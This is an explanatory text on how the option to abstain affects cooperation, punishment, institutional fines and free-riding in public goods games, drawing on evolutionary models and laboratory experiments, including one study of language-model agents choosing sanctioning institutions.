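Differences in how long joint projects last can also distort average cooperation, even if everyone starts out the same. In an experiment by Alistair Wilson and Hong Wu, pairs that could break up for good cooperated more than pairs that couldn't. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015), in *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, object that cooperation usually declines with time, so pairs that break up early contribute only their early, more cooperative rounds to the average.

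Suppose all pairs cooperate 80% of the time in their first five rounds and 40% in the next five. If every pair plays all ten rounds, the average is 60%. If half of the pairs break up after the fifth round, the average over the rounds actually played is 67%, even though the option to leave has not changed how often anyone cooperates in a given round. Comparing the same round with and without the option to leave would avoid this error, but the pairs that stay together might still be the more cooperative ones.

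Nosenzo and Tufano's exit version is the best evidence that people change their behaviour. All 68 students chose a contribution before anyone could cancel, so the rise from 22% to 47% can't have come from defectors leaving. People offer more when a partner can reject the deal, at least in a single round with a guaranteed minimum.

Selection also doesn't simply separate cooperators from defectors. In Hauk's experiment, 68 of 70 students showed signs of cooperating with some partners while defecting against others who had treated them in exactly the same way. Many began by cooperating with a few people and approached others once that had worked. When such a person leaves a relationship, the group hasn't necessarily lost a defector, since they may be cooperating elsewhere.

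Having a choice may affect cooperation even when people cannot leave. Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2003), in *The Role of Choice in Social Dilemma Experiments*, let some people choose between two presentations of the same prisoner's dilemma and assigned others to one of them. Cooperation was significantly higher in the games that people had chosen, although both presentations had the same incentives and choosing gave nobody a threat to use against a partner. Some of the extra effort in voluntary teams might therefore come from having agreed to take part, whether or not anyone would ever leave.

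## How the option to abstain affects punishment and other sanctions

A fine hurts only the defector, unlike withholding a contribution or walking out. In many experiments, people have paid to fine free-riders, even strangers they would never meet again. But a contributor who leaves the fining to others avoids the cost of fining and enjoys the same benefits. Theorists call this second-order free-riding.

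Once most people punish, defectors do badly and punishment can last. It is harder to explain how punishment begins, since the first punisher faces a population of defectors. The option to abstain may solve this problem, but the result depends on who can punish whom.

### The first punisher

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) studied groups of five strangers with c = 1 and r = 3. "Punishers" contribute, and after the round each pays 0.30 per defector to take 1 from every defector in the group. When all five take part, the payoffs are:

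| Group | Each punisher earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Five defectors | | 0 |
| One punisher, four defectors | −1.60 | −0.40 |
| Four punishers, one defector | 1.10 | −1.60 |
| Five punishers | 2.00 | |

A lone punisher loses 0.40 by contributing and another 1.20 by fining four defectors. They lose too, but in a large population most defectors never meet the punisher and earn 0, so people who copy those who earn more will not copy the punisher. When punishers are common, a defector saves only 0.40 by not contributing but pays 4 in fines.

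Abstainers can help a population move from defection to punishment. If abstainers earn 1, they do better than defectors in a population of defectors and replace them. A punisher who then appears among abstainers has nobody to fine. Two punishers who meet earn 2 each, so punishers can spread from small numbers as easily as ordinary cooperators can. Any defectors who appear later face an established population of punishers.

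### How long each strategy lasts

Hauert and colleagues tested this idea in a population of 100 in which players copied those who earned more and very rarely tried another strategy at random. In such a population, everyone nearly always uses the same strategy, so how it changes over time depends on how often a new strategy tried by one player spreads to everyone else.

| Existing population | Newcomer | Chance that the newcomer's strategy takes over |
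|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Abstainer | 25% |
| Abstainers | Cooperator | 7% |
| Abstainers | Punisher | 7% |
| Cooperators | Defector | 8% |
| Cooperators | Punisher | 1% |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 1% |

A punisher has practically no chance of taking over a population of defectors directly, but each period of abstention has an even chance of ending in a population of punishers instead of cooperators. Without punishers, the population would keep cycling through cooperation, defection and abstention, as described earlier.

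Punishers also last much longer than cooperators. The two earn the same when nobody defects, so a single cooperator who enters a population of 100 punishers can take over only by luck, with a 1% chance. Once cooperators have taken over, defectors can return. On average, a population of punishers survives about 100 cooperating newcomers, while a population of cooperators survives only about 12 defecting ones.

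The next table gives the share of time that the population spends in each state.

| Version of the game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | |
| Optional, without punishment | | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Optional, with punishment of defectors | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Optional, with punishment of defectors and abstainers | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

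In the optional game with punishment of defectors, people contribute 86% of the time and earn about 1.8 on average, well above the 1 they could get by staying out. In the compulsory game, defectors take over even if everyone starts as a punisher. Cooperators who don't punish replace the punishers by chance, defectors then replace the cooperators, and nothing removes the defectors. Hauert and colleagues found an exception when players experiment often. A steady supply of defectors then keeps punishers active and stops cooperators from replacing them, so punishment can survive even when participation is compulsory.

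Also fining cooperators who failed to punish made little difference. Such fines matter only when punishers, cooperators and defectors are all present, which is uncommon if players rarely experiment with other strategies. Fining abstainers, however, reduced the time spent contributing from 86% to 64%. The first punishers among abstainers then lower their own payoffs by fining nearly everyone, as the first punishers among defectors do, and their chance of taking over falls from 7% to 0.5%.

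James Fowler reported the basic result in 2005, but his model assumed that a cooperator could produce the public good alone and that punishers could identify people unwilling to punish even when there was nobody to punish. Without these assumptions, the outcome in an infinitely large population was unclear. Hauert and colleagues therefore modeled a finite population, in which chance can decide the outcome. Defectors are absent during part of each cycle, and punishers then lose nothing by being willing to punish, so their numbers can rise by chance.

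### When defectors and abstainers can also punish

Only contributors could punish in this model, but real people sometimes pay to punish those who contributed more than they did, a behaviour researchers call antisocial punishment. *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) reanalysed an experiment run in 16 cities. In 11 cities, including Boston and Nottingham, people who had given less than the punisher were significantly more likely to be punished than people who had given at least as much. The other five, including Minsk and Muscat, showed no significant difference.

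Rand and Nowak therefore let everyone punish. A player could contribute, defect or stay out, and could decide separately for contributors, defectors and abstainers whether to punish them, which makes 24 strategies. The next table shows the average level of cooperation across 100,000 random combinations of payoffs.

| Who can punish | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% |
| Cooperators, who can fine only defectors | 87% |
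| Everyone, who can fine anyone | 34% |

Punishment stops helping contributors because defectors and abstainers can also use it to protect themselves. In the five-player example, two contributors among three abstainers normally earn 2 each, while the abstainers earn 1 each. If the abstainers fine contributors, each contributor loses 3 and ends up with −1, while each abstainer still has 0.40. A lone abstainer among four defectors who fine abstainers ends up with −3, while each defector loses only 0.30. The population can therefore get stuck at defection or abstention as well as cooperation.

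On average, the strategies in use fined contributors 40% of the time, defectors 41% and abstainers 37%. Everyone would earn more if nobody punished, but any type that stopped punishing could be replaced by another type. Punishing is therefore self-interested in this model, and refraining from it is cooperative.

Rand and Nowak sampled some very harsh fines, averaging more than seven times the cost of contributing. Harsh fines make it easy for every type of player to defend itself, and cooperation exceeded 65% only where the public good was valuable and fines were very small, averaging 0.11. But the sampling doesn't account for the result, which was much the same at the original payoffs, where the fine equals the contribution.

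When participation was compulsory and everyone could punish, cooperators never did better than defectors, and defectors who fined contributors were always the most common type. Abstention still allows some cooperation through the older cycle, so the objection is mainly to the claim that abstention makes punishment work.

### Who should be able to punish whom?

In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) argue that theorists often influence the result by choosing which strategies to include. In the 2007 model, two of the four strategies contribute and only one defects, so even random changes in strategy would produce more contributors than defectors. García and Traulsen recommend including every strategy of the same complexity, unless the situation gives a reason to exclude some.

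Abstainers might be unable to punish people according to their contributions, since someone who stays away from a joint hunt, for example, can't see who worked hard. If abstainers can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, of which four contribute, four defect and one abstains. This set no longer favours contributors over defectors, and defectors can still punish contributors. When players strongly favour copying higher earners, García and Traulsen find as much cooperation with these nine strategies as with the original four, whereas cooperation collapses with all 24.

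When participation is optional, abstainers can displace defectors who fine contributors, because abstainers earn more and aren't subject to these fines. Abstainers can't stop contributors from spreading, so the population keeps changing until contributors who punish defectors take over. Antisocial punishment by defectors doesn't prevent this, but punishment by or against abstainers can.

Whether abstainers can avoid sanctions depends on the case. A household that keeps its own garden may be beyond the reach of a village work party, while a country that leaves a trade bloc may face tariffs from the remaining members. García and Traulsen (2019) studied coordinated punishment in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*. They found that it could emerge even with a full set of strategies, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited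 how long it lasted.

### Fines from an institution

An institution can avoid some of these problems by collecting fines itself. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012) modelled such fines in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*. Participants pay an entry fee, g, and an authority always identifies defectors. The model assumes away second-order free-riding, since nobody can refuse to support the fines, and antisocial punishment, since nobody can use them against contributors. The only remaining question is how large the fines must be.

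Unlike in the usual public goods game, contributors get nothing back from their own payment, because only the other participants share the proceeds. If m people take part, the authority fines the defectors a total of mI, where I is an amount per participant. The defectors split this fine equally, so a lone defector pays far more than one of many.

Suppose that all n players must take part. If the others all contribute, a defector saves c but pays the whole fine of nI, so contributing is better when I is above c/n. If the others all defect, each defector pays only I, so contributing is better only when I is above c. In a compulsory game, both full cooperation and full defection are therefore stable when

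c/n < I < c.

A population that starts with too few contributors ends up with everyone defecting. If a share x of the population contributes, a defector's expected fine is I(1 + x + x² + … + x^(n − 1)). The share of contributors grows only if this fine is larger than c. The results below use n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Fine per participant (I) | Fine for a lone defector | Fine for each of five defectors | Share who must contribute at the start for cooperation to win in the compulsory game | Long-run result in the optional game |
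|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | No share is enough | Mostly abstention |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 89% | Full cooperation |
| 0.55 | 2.75 | 0.55 | 46% | Full cooperation |
| 0.70 | 3.50 | 0.70 | 30% | Full cooperation |
| 1.20 | 6.00 | 1.20 | Any share above zero | Full cooperation |

At I = 0.25, everyone in a group of defectors loses 0.75, counting the entry fee. A lone contributor loses 1.50, so nobody in the compulsory game has a reason to start contributing. In the optional game, people can leave and get 0. Once nearly everyone has left, a few contributors can make up almost all of the participants. They earn 1.50 each when they meet, and others copy them. If defectors spread before contributors become common, everyone leaves again and the process restarts. Otherwise, the fines are large enough to keep defectors out for good.

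Sasaki and colleagues proved that this eventually happens whenever I is above c/n, as long as full cooperation pays more than staying out and people occasionally experiment. It may take a long time and involve violent swings. An institution that starts with a population of defectors needs an I of just over 0.20 if people can stay out, but just over 1 if they can't.

The saving matters if participants have to fund the institution. If each pays I on top of the entry fee, whether or not anyone is fined, full cooperation is worth about 1.30 per person with the smaller fines and 0.50 with the larger ones.

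Rewards work differently from punishment. In a compulsory game, moderate rewards lead to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, and full cooperation requires an incentive I greater than the contribution cost c. Letting people stay out doesn't lower that requirement. With small rewards, it can even eliminate cooperation, because the average participant loses money and people leave.

The result depends on fines that weigh more heavily on each defector when there are fewer defectors. Sasaki and colleagues found that the result also holds if the authority singles out one defector as an example or takes time to deal with each offender. But a fixed fine below c doesn't make contributing worthwhile in this game, however many others contribute, so full cooperation isn't stable whether or not players can abstain.

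### An experiment with fines and rewards

In Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, 144 students in Brescia played in groups of six that changed every round. A student could pay 10 units of money to give the other five a total of 20. After ten practice rounds, the students played ten more under one of six sets of rules. Some sets let students stay out for a payoff of 0, and some added a fixed fine of 5 for not giving or a reward of 5 for giving.

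| | Helped, compulsory | Helped, optional (participants only) | Stayed out | Average gain over ten rounds, compulsory | Average gain over ten rounds, optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine or reward | 15% | 21% | 1% | 15 | 21 |
| Fine of 5 | 55% | 45% | 15% | 33 | 15 |
| Reward of 5 | 32% | 49% | 2% | 48 | 72 |

The option to stay out was associated with more cooperation when there were rewards and less when there were fines, which is nearly the reverse of what Sasaki and colleagues predicted. Under fines, students helped in about 38% of cases when they could stay out, counting those who did, compared with 55% when they couldn't.

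However, the experiment isn't a close test of the theory. The fine was fixed and smaller than the cost of helping, so a self-interested student would never help. Staying out also earned a student no more than mutual defection would have without a fine. Each helper added 4 to every other player's payoff, so with the fine, a student who didn't intend to help gained by leaving only if fewer than two of the other five would help. Students who had helped less during practice tended to leave more, but those who stayed did not help more than students who had to play.

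The improvement with rewards is harder to explain, because hardly anyone left and so it can't have come from defectors staying away. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that a reward combined with a free choice led students to expect better behaviour from one another. The experimenters' bonuses account for part of the higher gain, but even without them students gained about 48 units in the optional version and 32 in the compulsory one.

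Only one session of 24 students played under each set of rules, and the students in a session kept meeting one another. A few generous or selfish people could therefore have affected a whole session. The statistical tests treat the students as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

### Punishment by other players in Italian towns

*Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment* (Pancotto, Righi and Takács, 2023) reports an experiment with 236 people recruited from the general population of several Italian towns, though students and young people were overrepresented. Participants played in groups of four, and each had 40 tokens. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them among those taking part. Anyone who stayed out kept their 40 tokens. In some games, players could spend 4 or 8 tokens to remove three times as many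 from another group member, including one who had stayed out.

| Average contribution per participant, in tokens | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| With punishment | 26.4 | 27.6 |

Despite the paper's title, contributions were highest when people could punish and nobody could leave. In the optional game with punishment, contributions averaged only about 22 tokens per person, counting the 38 people who stayed out as contributing nothing. Punishment also seems to have discouraged some people from taking part. Among the 176 people who played both optional games, 12 stayed out when there was no punishment and 32 when there was, even though people who stayed out could still be punished.

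The advantage of the compulsory game is small and uncertain. People always played it last, after they had seen others' contributions and decided whom to punish, so learning could explain some of the increase in contributions. Most of the difference came from a smaller experiment with 60 people. In the larger one, with 176 people, average contributions were 27.2 tokens in the optional game with punishment and 27.4 in the compulsory one.

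### Do abstainers punish contributors?

In Rand and Nowak's model, most punishment of contributors comes from abstainers. To see whether people behave this way, Rand and Nowak ran two online experiments with groups of four. Participants could contribute up to 40 cents or stay out for 50 cents, and then played a compulsory game with other people. In the first experiment, those who had stayed out contributed less in the compulsory game. In the second, which involved 196 people, they also spent more punishing those who contributed the maximum.

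Pancotto and colleagues did not find this second pattern. People who took part but contributed little did most of the punishing of high contributors. Those who preferred to stay out punished high contributors very little in the optional game. When they had to play, they were no more likely than others to punish them, though the sample of 38 such people could have been too small to detect a moderate difference. They contributed about 24 tokens in the compulsory game with punishment, compared with 28 for everyone else, so they weren't complete free-riders.

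Different kinds of people may have abstained in the two experiments. Online, staying out paid 10 cents more than keeping one's money in a group where nobody contributed, so it appealed to anyone who expected little from the others. In Italy, staying out paid no more than keeping one's money in such a group. Without punishment, a free-rider there could gain but not lose by taking part, so those who opted out anyway may have wanted to avoid dealing with other people.

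The Italian results don't exactly match either set of assumptions about punishment. Abstainers rarely punished, as in García and Traulsen's nine strategies, but high contributors punished abstainers about as much as they punished low contributors. This is closest to the version of the 2007 model in which punishers also fine abstainers. In that version, punishment still helps contributors, but less than when punishers don't fine abstainers.

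### Choosing a group with sanctions

People may also be able to choose whether to join a group that punishes. Hauert and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which most participants came to prefer a group with punishment, usually after initial reluctance. They suggest that people who accept the possibility of punishment are unlikely to defect, which makes such a group safer for contributors. This choice differs from an option to abstain because everyone still has to play a public goods game and can choose only which institution to play under.

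Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave large language models the same kind of choice. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Before each round, every copy joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. Each copy had 20 tokens to contribute, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6.

Copies of Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. Copies of o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose it 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. The other reasoning models also contributed less than the conventional ones. One version of o3-mini always chose sanctions but contributed only 11.1 tokens. These models are old, and the results may not apply to current ones. None of the models could refuse to play, so the experiment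 also can't show how an option to abstain would affect language models.

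## When free-riding persists despite the option to leave

Most models in which the option to leave helps contributors assume that abstainers get none of the public good, that abstaining yields a higher payoff than belonging to a group of defectors, and that a few contributors can earn a good return on their own. If one of these assumptions fails, free-riding can continue even though anyone can leave, or everyone might leave and nobody provides the good.

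### Goods that outsiders still enjoy

Suppose Ana, Ben and Dan live beside a river and can pay for a flood wall that protects all three houses. Dan's house stays dry whether or not he joins the project. When the benefit reaches abstainers like this, an abstainer in the three-player example (c = 1, r = 1.4) gets a third of the pot, like everyone else. The last column of the table assumes that staying out brings no other income.

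| The other two players | Contribute | Defect | Stay out of an excludable good | Stay out of a non-excludable good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| One contributes, one defects | −0.07 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Both defect | −0.53 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

When people who stay out still receive a share of the good, staying out earns exactly what defecting earns. Nobody gains by leaving a group of defectors, so abstainers can't displace them. If the others walk out, Dan does no worse than he would under mutual defection. Having fewer participants doesn't help contributors either. With an excludable good, a contributor gets back 0.70 of each 1 contributed when only two people take part. Here the contributor gets back 0.47 however many stay out, because the return is still divided among everyone.

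The option to leave adds no threat of its own, but it could still help players with short memories keep track of a punishment, as any second visible way of contributing nothing would.

If Dan can also earn 0.10 at home while the others build, free-riding becomes more profitable. Someone who abandons a cooperating group gets 1.03 in the first round and 0.10 in every later one, so grim trigger sustains cooperation only if the discount factor is at least 0.68, compared with 0.57 in the compulsory game.

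### The race to stay out

Economists have asked whether better negotiation would solve the problem. Suppose a wall costs 1.5 and is worth 1 to each household. The households that come to a meeting will agree on the plan that is best for them and split the cost equally.

If all three come, each gains 0.50. If two come, they still build the wall and gain 0.25 each, while the absent household gains 1. One household alone won't build, since the wall would cost more than it is worth to that household. So if the other two plan to come, a household does better by staying home, even though the meeting works perfectly.

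In one kind of equilibrium, exactly two households attend and the third free-rides, but nothing determines which one stays home. If the households can't settle that in advance and all behave alike, they can also reach an equilibrium in which each attends with probability one half. The wall is then built only half the time. With six households and the same costs, each attends with probability of about 18%, and the chance that at least two come falls to 28%. That chance approaches 19% as the number of households grows, although a wall that protects more houses is worth more.

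Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, summarises two general results of this kind. Saijo and Yamato (1999) showed that participation falls as the number of people rises. Dixit and Olson (2000) showed that the chance of an efficient outcome also falls when people randomise in this way.

When households decide one after another, each has a reason to refuse first. If Dan announces that he won't come, Ana and Ben know that the wall depends on both of them, so they attend for 0.25 each rather than get nothing, and Dan ends up 0.75 ahead of each of them. McEvoy (2009), in *Not it*, tested this prediction in experiments where people could opt out of a coalition in real time and the good required a minimum number of members. Participants' behaviour fitted the theory better when free-riders earned much more than members.

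Ana and Ben could announce that they will build only if all three households join. If Dan believed them, he would join, because he would get 0.50 instead of nothing. But once he has refused, they still gain by building without him, so he has little reason to believe them. A binding requirement that everyone join would remove the incentive to opt out first, but a single household that refused anyway could stop the whole project.

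The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which the good isn't produced from cases in which some people produce it while others free-ride. A right to opt out can lead to either here. The result is efficient but unequal when two households pay, and everyone loses when fewer than two come.

### When two people are too few

Even if a group can exclude outsiders, abstention may not restore cooperation. In the 2007 model of Hauert and colleagues, abstainers displace defectors, and then a few contributors who punish defectors displace the abstainers. In *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?* (2009), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that this sequence depends on special assumptions about payoffs. They considered goods that larger groups produce more or less efficiently, goods that do or don't diminish as more people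 use them, and cases where free-riding has a higher payoff than opting out.

The next table shows why scale matters. It uses the earlier six-player game with c = 1 and σ = 1, and gives the payoff per participant when all participants contribute. In all three cases, each member of a full group earns 2.60.

| Contributors who turn up | Pot shared among participants, r = 3.6 | Each contribution gives every participant 0.60 | Task that needs at least four people |
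|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| 6 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |

The route works in the first case because two contributors who happen to meet earn far more than abstainers. Hunting small animals can be like this. Hadza hunters in Tanzania sometimes eat small kills in the bush before returning to camp, so those who stayed behind get none of the meat, and each hunter in a pair can eat as well as each hunter in a group of six.

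The middle case is a non-rival good, such as a members-only radio station, where one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A smaller audience doesn't improve anyone's reception, but each departure removes a possible contributor. Two contributors earn only 0.20 each, so they would have done better by staying out. If contributors make up 1% of the population and everyone else abstains, a contributor meets exactly one other in about 5% of games, and meets the three others needed to earn more than σ in about one game in 100,000. Even with no defectors, contributors would have to reach about 44% of the population before they earned more than abstainers.

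The last case has strong economies of scale. In the Indonesian village of Lamalera, people hunt whales together, which two people could hardly do alone. Building forts and irrigation works is similarly difficult for so few people. With a minimum crew of four, contributors would need to make up about 52% of the population. Punishers face the same obstacle as ordinary contributors, since their problem at this stage is a lack of partners rather than defectors.

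When the good is non-rival, a lower outside payoff can again let punishers spread among abstainers. If σ were 0.10, two punishers earning 0.20 each would do better than abstainers. They would still need fines later, because a contributor gets back only 0.60 of each 1 paid in, however small the group. Boun My and Chalvignac's Strasbourg experiment also used a non-rival good. If two students had each contributed all 10 of their tokens, they would have received 15 apiece, more than the 11 that some students could get by sitting out but less than the 16 that others could.

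Diseconomies of scale have the opposite effect. On a small berry patch, the first two pickers may do very well, so cooperation restarts easily. As more people join, each may earn less than they could elsewhere. Some people then keep abstaining indefinitely, but this does no harm because the patch can't support everyone.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing returns to scale*, found that punishers can dominate a population if returns increase strongly enough with the number of contributors. This is compatible with the table, where large groups do well in every column. Economies of scale become an obstacle when contributors have to start from a population in which almost nobody takes part.

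### Free-riders who keep their outside income

For optional participation to sustain cooperation, defectors must also give something up by taking part. Someone who joins a hunting party leaves the garden for the day. If the whole party is lazy and catches nothing, its members do worse than those who stayed home to weed. But in many small-scale societies, hunters bring their kills back to camp, so a free-rider can weed all day and still ask for meat in the evening.

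If free-riders could also earn σ, a group of them would earn as much as a group of abstainers. In the 2007 model, a single abstainer had a 25% chance of taking over a population of 100 in which everyone else was a free-rider. With equal earnings, that chance would fall to 1%, the level expected from luck alone, so free-riding would last much longer. Once contributors returned, free-riders would again exploit them while still collecting σ.

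So the same activity can fit the theory or not, depending on where people eat the meat.

### Abstainers who help or harm the good

People who stay out can also improve or damage the public good, as when private patients relieve crowding in a public clinic. Song and colleagues added this effect to the 2007 model and kept its group size and fines.

The next table shows what happens at r = 3 when each abstainer adds 1 to the pot or removes 1, a third of what a contribution adds.

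| Abstainers in the group of five | Each defector's payoff if all participants defect and each abstainer adds 1 | Each contributor's payoff if all participants contribute and each abstainer removes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Helpful abstainers support the defectors who remain in the game. Across the four rows, a defector averages 0.60, which is the σ at which Song and colleagues find that the advantage switches between defectors and abstainers. When σ is 0.50, abstainers can't displace defectors, and the population spends practically all its time defecting, whereas without the outside help it would spend 86% of its time as punishers. When σ is 1, abstainers displace defectors again, and punishers prevail 88% of the time.

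Harmful abstainers still displace defectors, but they then make it harder for contributors to return. Two contributors in a group with three harmful abstainers earn 0.50 each. If abstainers earn σ = 1, the pair would do better to abstain, and abstainers prevail 85% of the time and punishers 13%. If σ is 0.50, a pair earns as much as abstainers do and larger groups of contributors earn more, so punishers still prevail.

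Abstainers' effect on the good also changes how high r must be for punishers to make up more than half of the long-run outcome. With σ at 1, r must be at least 2 if abstainers have no effect, about 1.4 if each adds 1, and above 3 if each removes 1. Helpful abstainers therefore let punishment survive with a less valuable good, but only if staying out also has a high payoff. In the clinic example, private care would have to be attractive enough to draw free-riders away from the public system, even though their leaving makes that system more pleasant for the free-riders who remain.

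*Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto, 2024) studied the same two effects without punishment, in an infinitely large population with groups of five and r = 3. Contributors survived only when staying out had a positive payoff and abstainers did no damage. Even then, too much help from abstainers eliminated the contributors.

In one of their cases, abstainers earn 0.40 each and each adds 0.90 to the pot. The population ends up with only defectors and abstainers. By their formulas, about 31% of people abstain in this mixture, because at that point defectors also earn 0.40 and have no reason to leave. Contributing would earn more than defecting only if more than about 46% abstained. What abstainers add to the pot keeps too many defectors in the game, so groups never become small enough for contributors to do better.

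The two models give different results for harmful abstainers. Khatun and colleagues find that everyone ends up abstaining whenever staying out has a positive payoff and abstainers do damage, while punishers in Song and colleagues' model can survive considerable damage. The models differ in punishment, but also in how they treat someone who participates alone. In Song and colleagues' model, a lone participant gets σ, the same payoff as an abstainer. In Khatun and colleagues' model, a lone participant gets the outside payoff but also bears all the damage from the four people who stayed out. When nearly everyone abstains, the first contributors are almost always alone, so under this second assumption even slight damage stops them from spreading. The assumption suits a person who has to maintain a vandalised building alone, but not a game that is called off when too few people come.

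### Punished defectors who leave

Competition between groups could in principle offset some of these problems, because groups with many contributors may replace groups with few. In *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022) simulated 128 groups of equal size. One group began with only punishers and the rest with only defectors. Simulated individuals mostly copied higher earners in their own group. Occasionally two groups met, and the one with more contributors was more likely to take over the other. The researchers ran each version 100 times for 2,000 periods and averaged the results from the second half of each run.

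In groups of 20, 40 and 60, the option to stay out never raised cooperation noticeably and usually lowered it. In groups of 80, 100 and 120, it raised cooperation only when the payoff for staying out was between about 0.80 and 1.00, and 0.95 was best. At 1.05, cooperation fell far below its level in the compulsory game.

Everyone starts with 1, a contribution costs 0.20, and full cooperation pays each player 1.30. If everyone defects and no one punishes, each player earns 1.00. The helpful range is therefore below what mutual defection pays, contrary to the usual assumption, so the option can't have worked by drawing people out of groups where everyone defects. The payoffs below follow from the model's formulas for a group with only punishers and defectors.

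| Punishers in the group | Each defector earns | Each punisher earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | |
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 100% | | 1.30 |

With an outside payoff of 0.95, defectors do better by leaving once punishers exceed about 17% of the group. Their departure raises punishers' payoffs, since there are fewer people to fine. But punishers also do better by leaving when they make up less than half of the group, so the option to leave removes both defectors and punishers. At 1.05, every defector in such a group would rather leave, and so would punishers until they exceeded 64%. Most people then stop taking part, and competition between groups can't restore cooperation.

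Shin and colleagues speculate that group size matters because successful behaviour spreads more slowly through a large group, so large differences between groups last longer and a cooperative group that takes over an uncooperative one has more effect. In the simulations with an outside payoff of 0.925, about 20% of people abstained whatever the group size. In groups of 20, they replaced contributors and defectors in similar numbers. In groups of 120, defection fell much more and cooperation rose.

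This model leaves out one of the main benefits of abstention. The value of the public good depends on contributors as a share of the whole group, including members who stay out, so a contributor's return never improves as a result of others leaving. The simulations are good evidence that the option to leave can weaken punishment, but they can't show how that harm compares with the gain from smaller groups.

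### Outside payoffs that are too low or too high

Without fines, players have no reason to leave if leaving has a lower payoff than mutual defection. Song and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of payoffs, and defection took over in the vast majority of cases where staying out had a negative payoff. The option to leave also does little to sustain cooperation when its payoff equals that of mutual defection, as in Nakamaru and Yokoyama's simulations.

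As σ approaches the payoff from full cooperation, people leave readily but have little reason to come back. In the six-player game with r = 3.6, when most people abstain, a contributor usually meets just one other participant. The contributor earns 2.60 if that person contributes and 0.80 if that person defects.

| Outside payoff σ | Chance that the partner contributes, needed to make joining worthwhile | Gain from full cooperation over staying out |
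|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Any chance | 2.10 |
| 1.00 | 11% | 1.60 |
| 1.50 | 39% | 1.10 |
| 2.00 | 67% | 0.60 |
| 2.50 | 94% | 0.10 |

When σ, the payoff for staying out, is 2.50, a few defectors are enough to keep contributors away. Contributors also lose little by staying out, since full cooperation would earn each member only 0.10 more. In the repeated game, retaliation fails even before σ gets close to the payoff from full cooperation, because a round outside then reduces the defector's payoff too little to deter defection.

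### Defection and abstention as failures

The good goes unprovided whether everyone keeps defecting or everyone abstains, but the payoffs differ. In the six-player game, each player earns 0 if everyone defects and σ if everyone abstains. General abstention is also easier to reverse than universal defection, if two contributors can do well together.

In some models, the option to leave replaces free-riding with non-participation. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) added a stage in which two players can commit themselves before they play. Players accepted commitments more often when they could abstain, but then mostly stayed out instead of cooperating. The researchers compared a strict scheme, which rewarded committed players only if they cooperated, with a flexible one, which also rewarded them if they abstained.

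An option to leave can also destroy existing cooperation, as with the small rewards discussed earlier. *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (2013) identifies a range of rewards where this happens. In that range, compulsory participation yields more contributions however they are counted, because the public good is partly provided when participation is compulsory but not provided at all when people can leave.

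Universal abstention can be worse than universal defection. In one of Khatun and colleagues' cases, staying out costs 0.50 and each abstainer removes 0.80 from the pot. Depending on where it starts, the population ends up with everyone defecting and earning 0, or everyone abstaining and losing 0.50. The abstainers remain stuck because the first person to return would lose 3.70.
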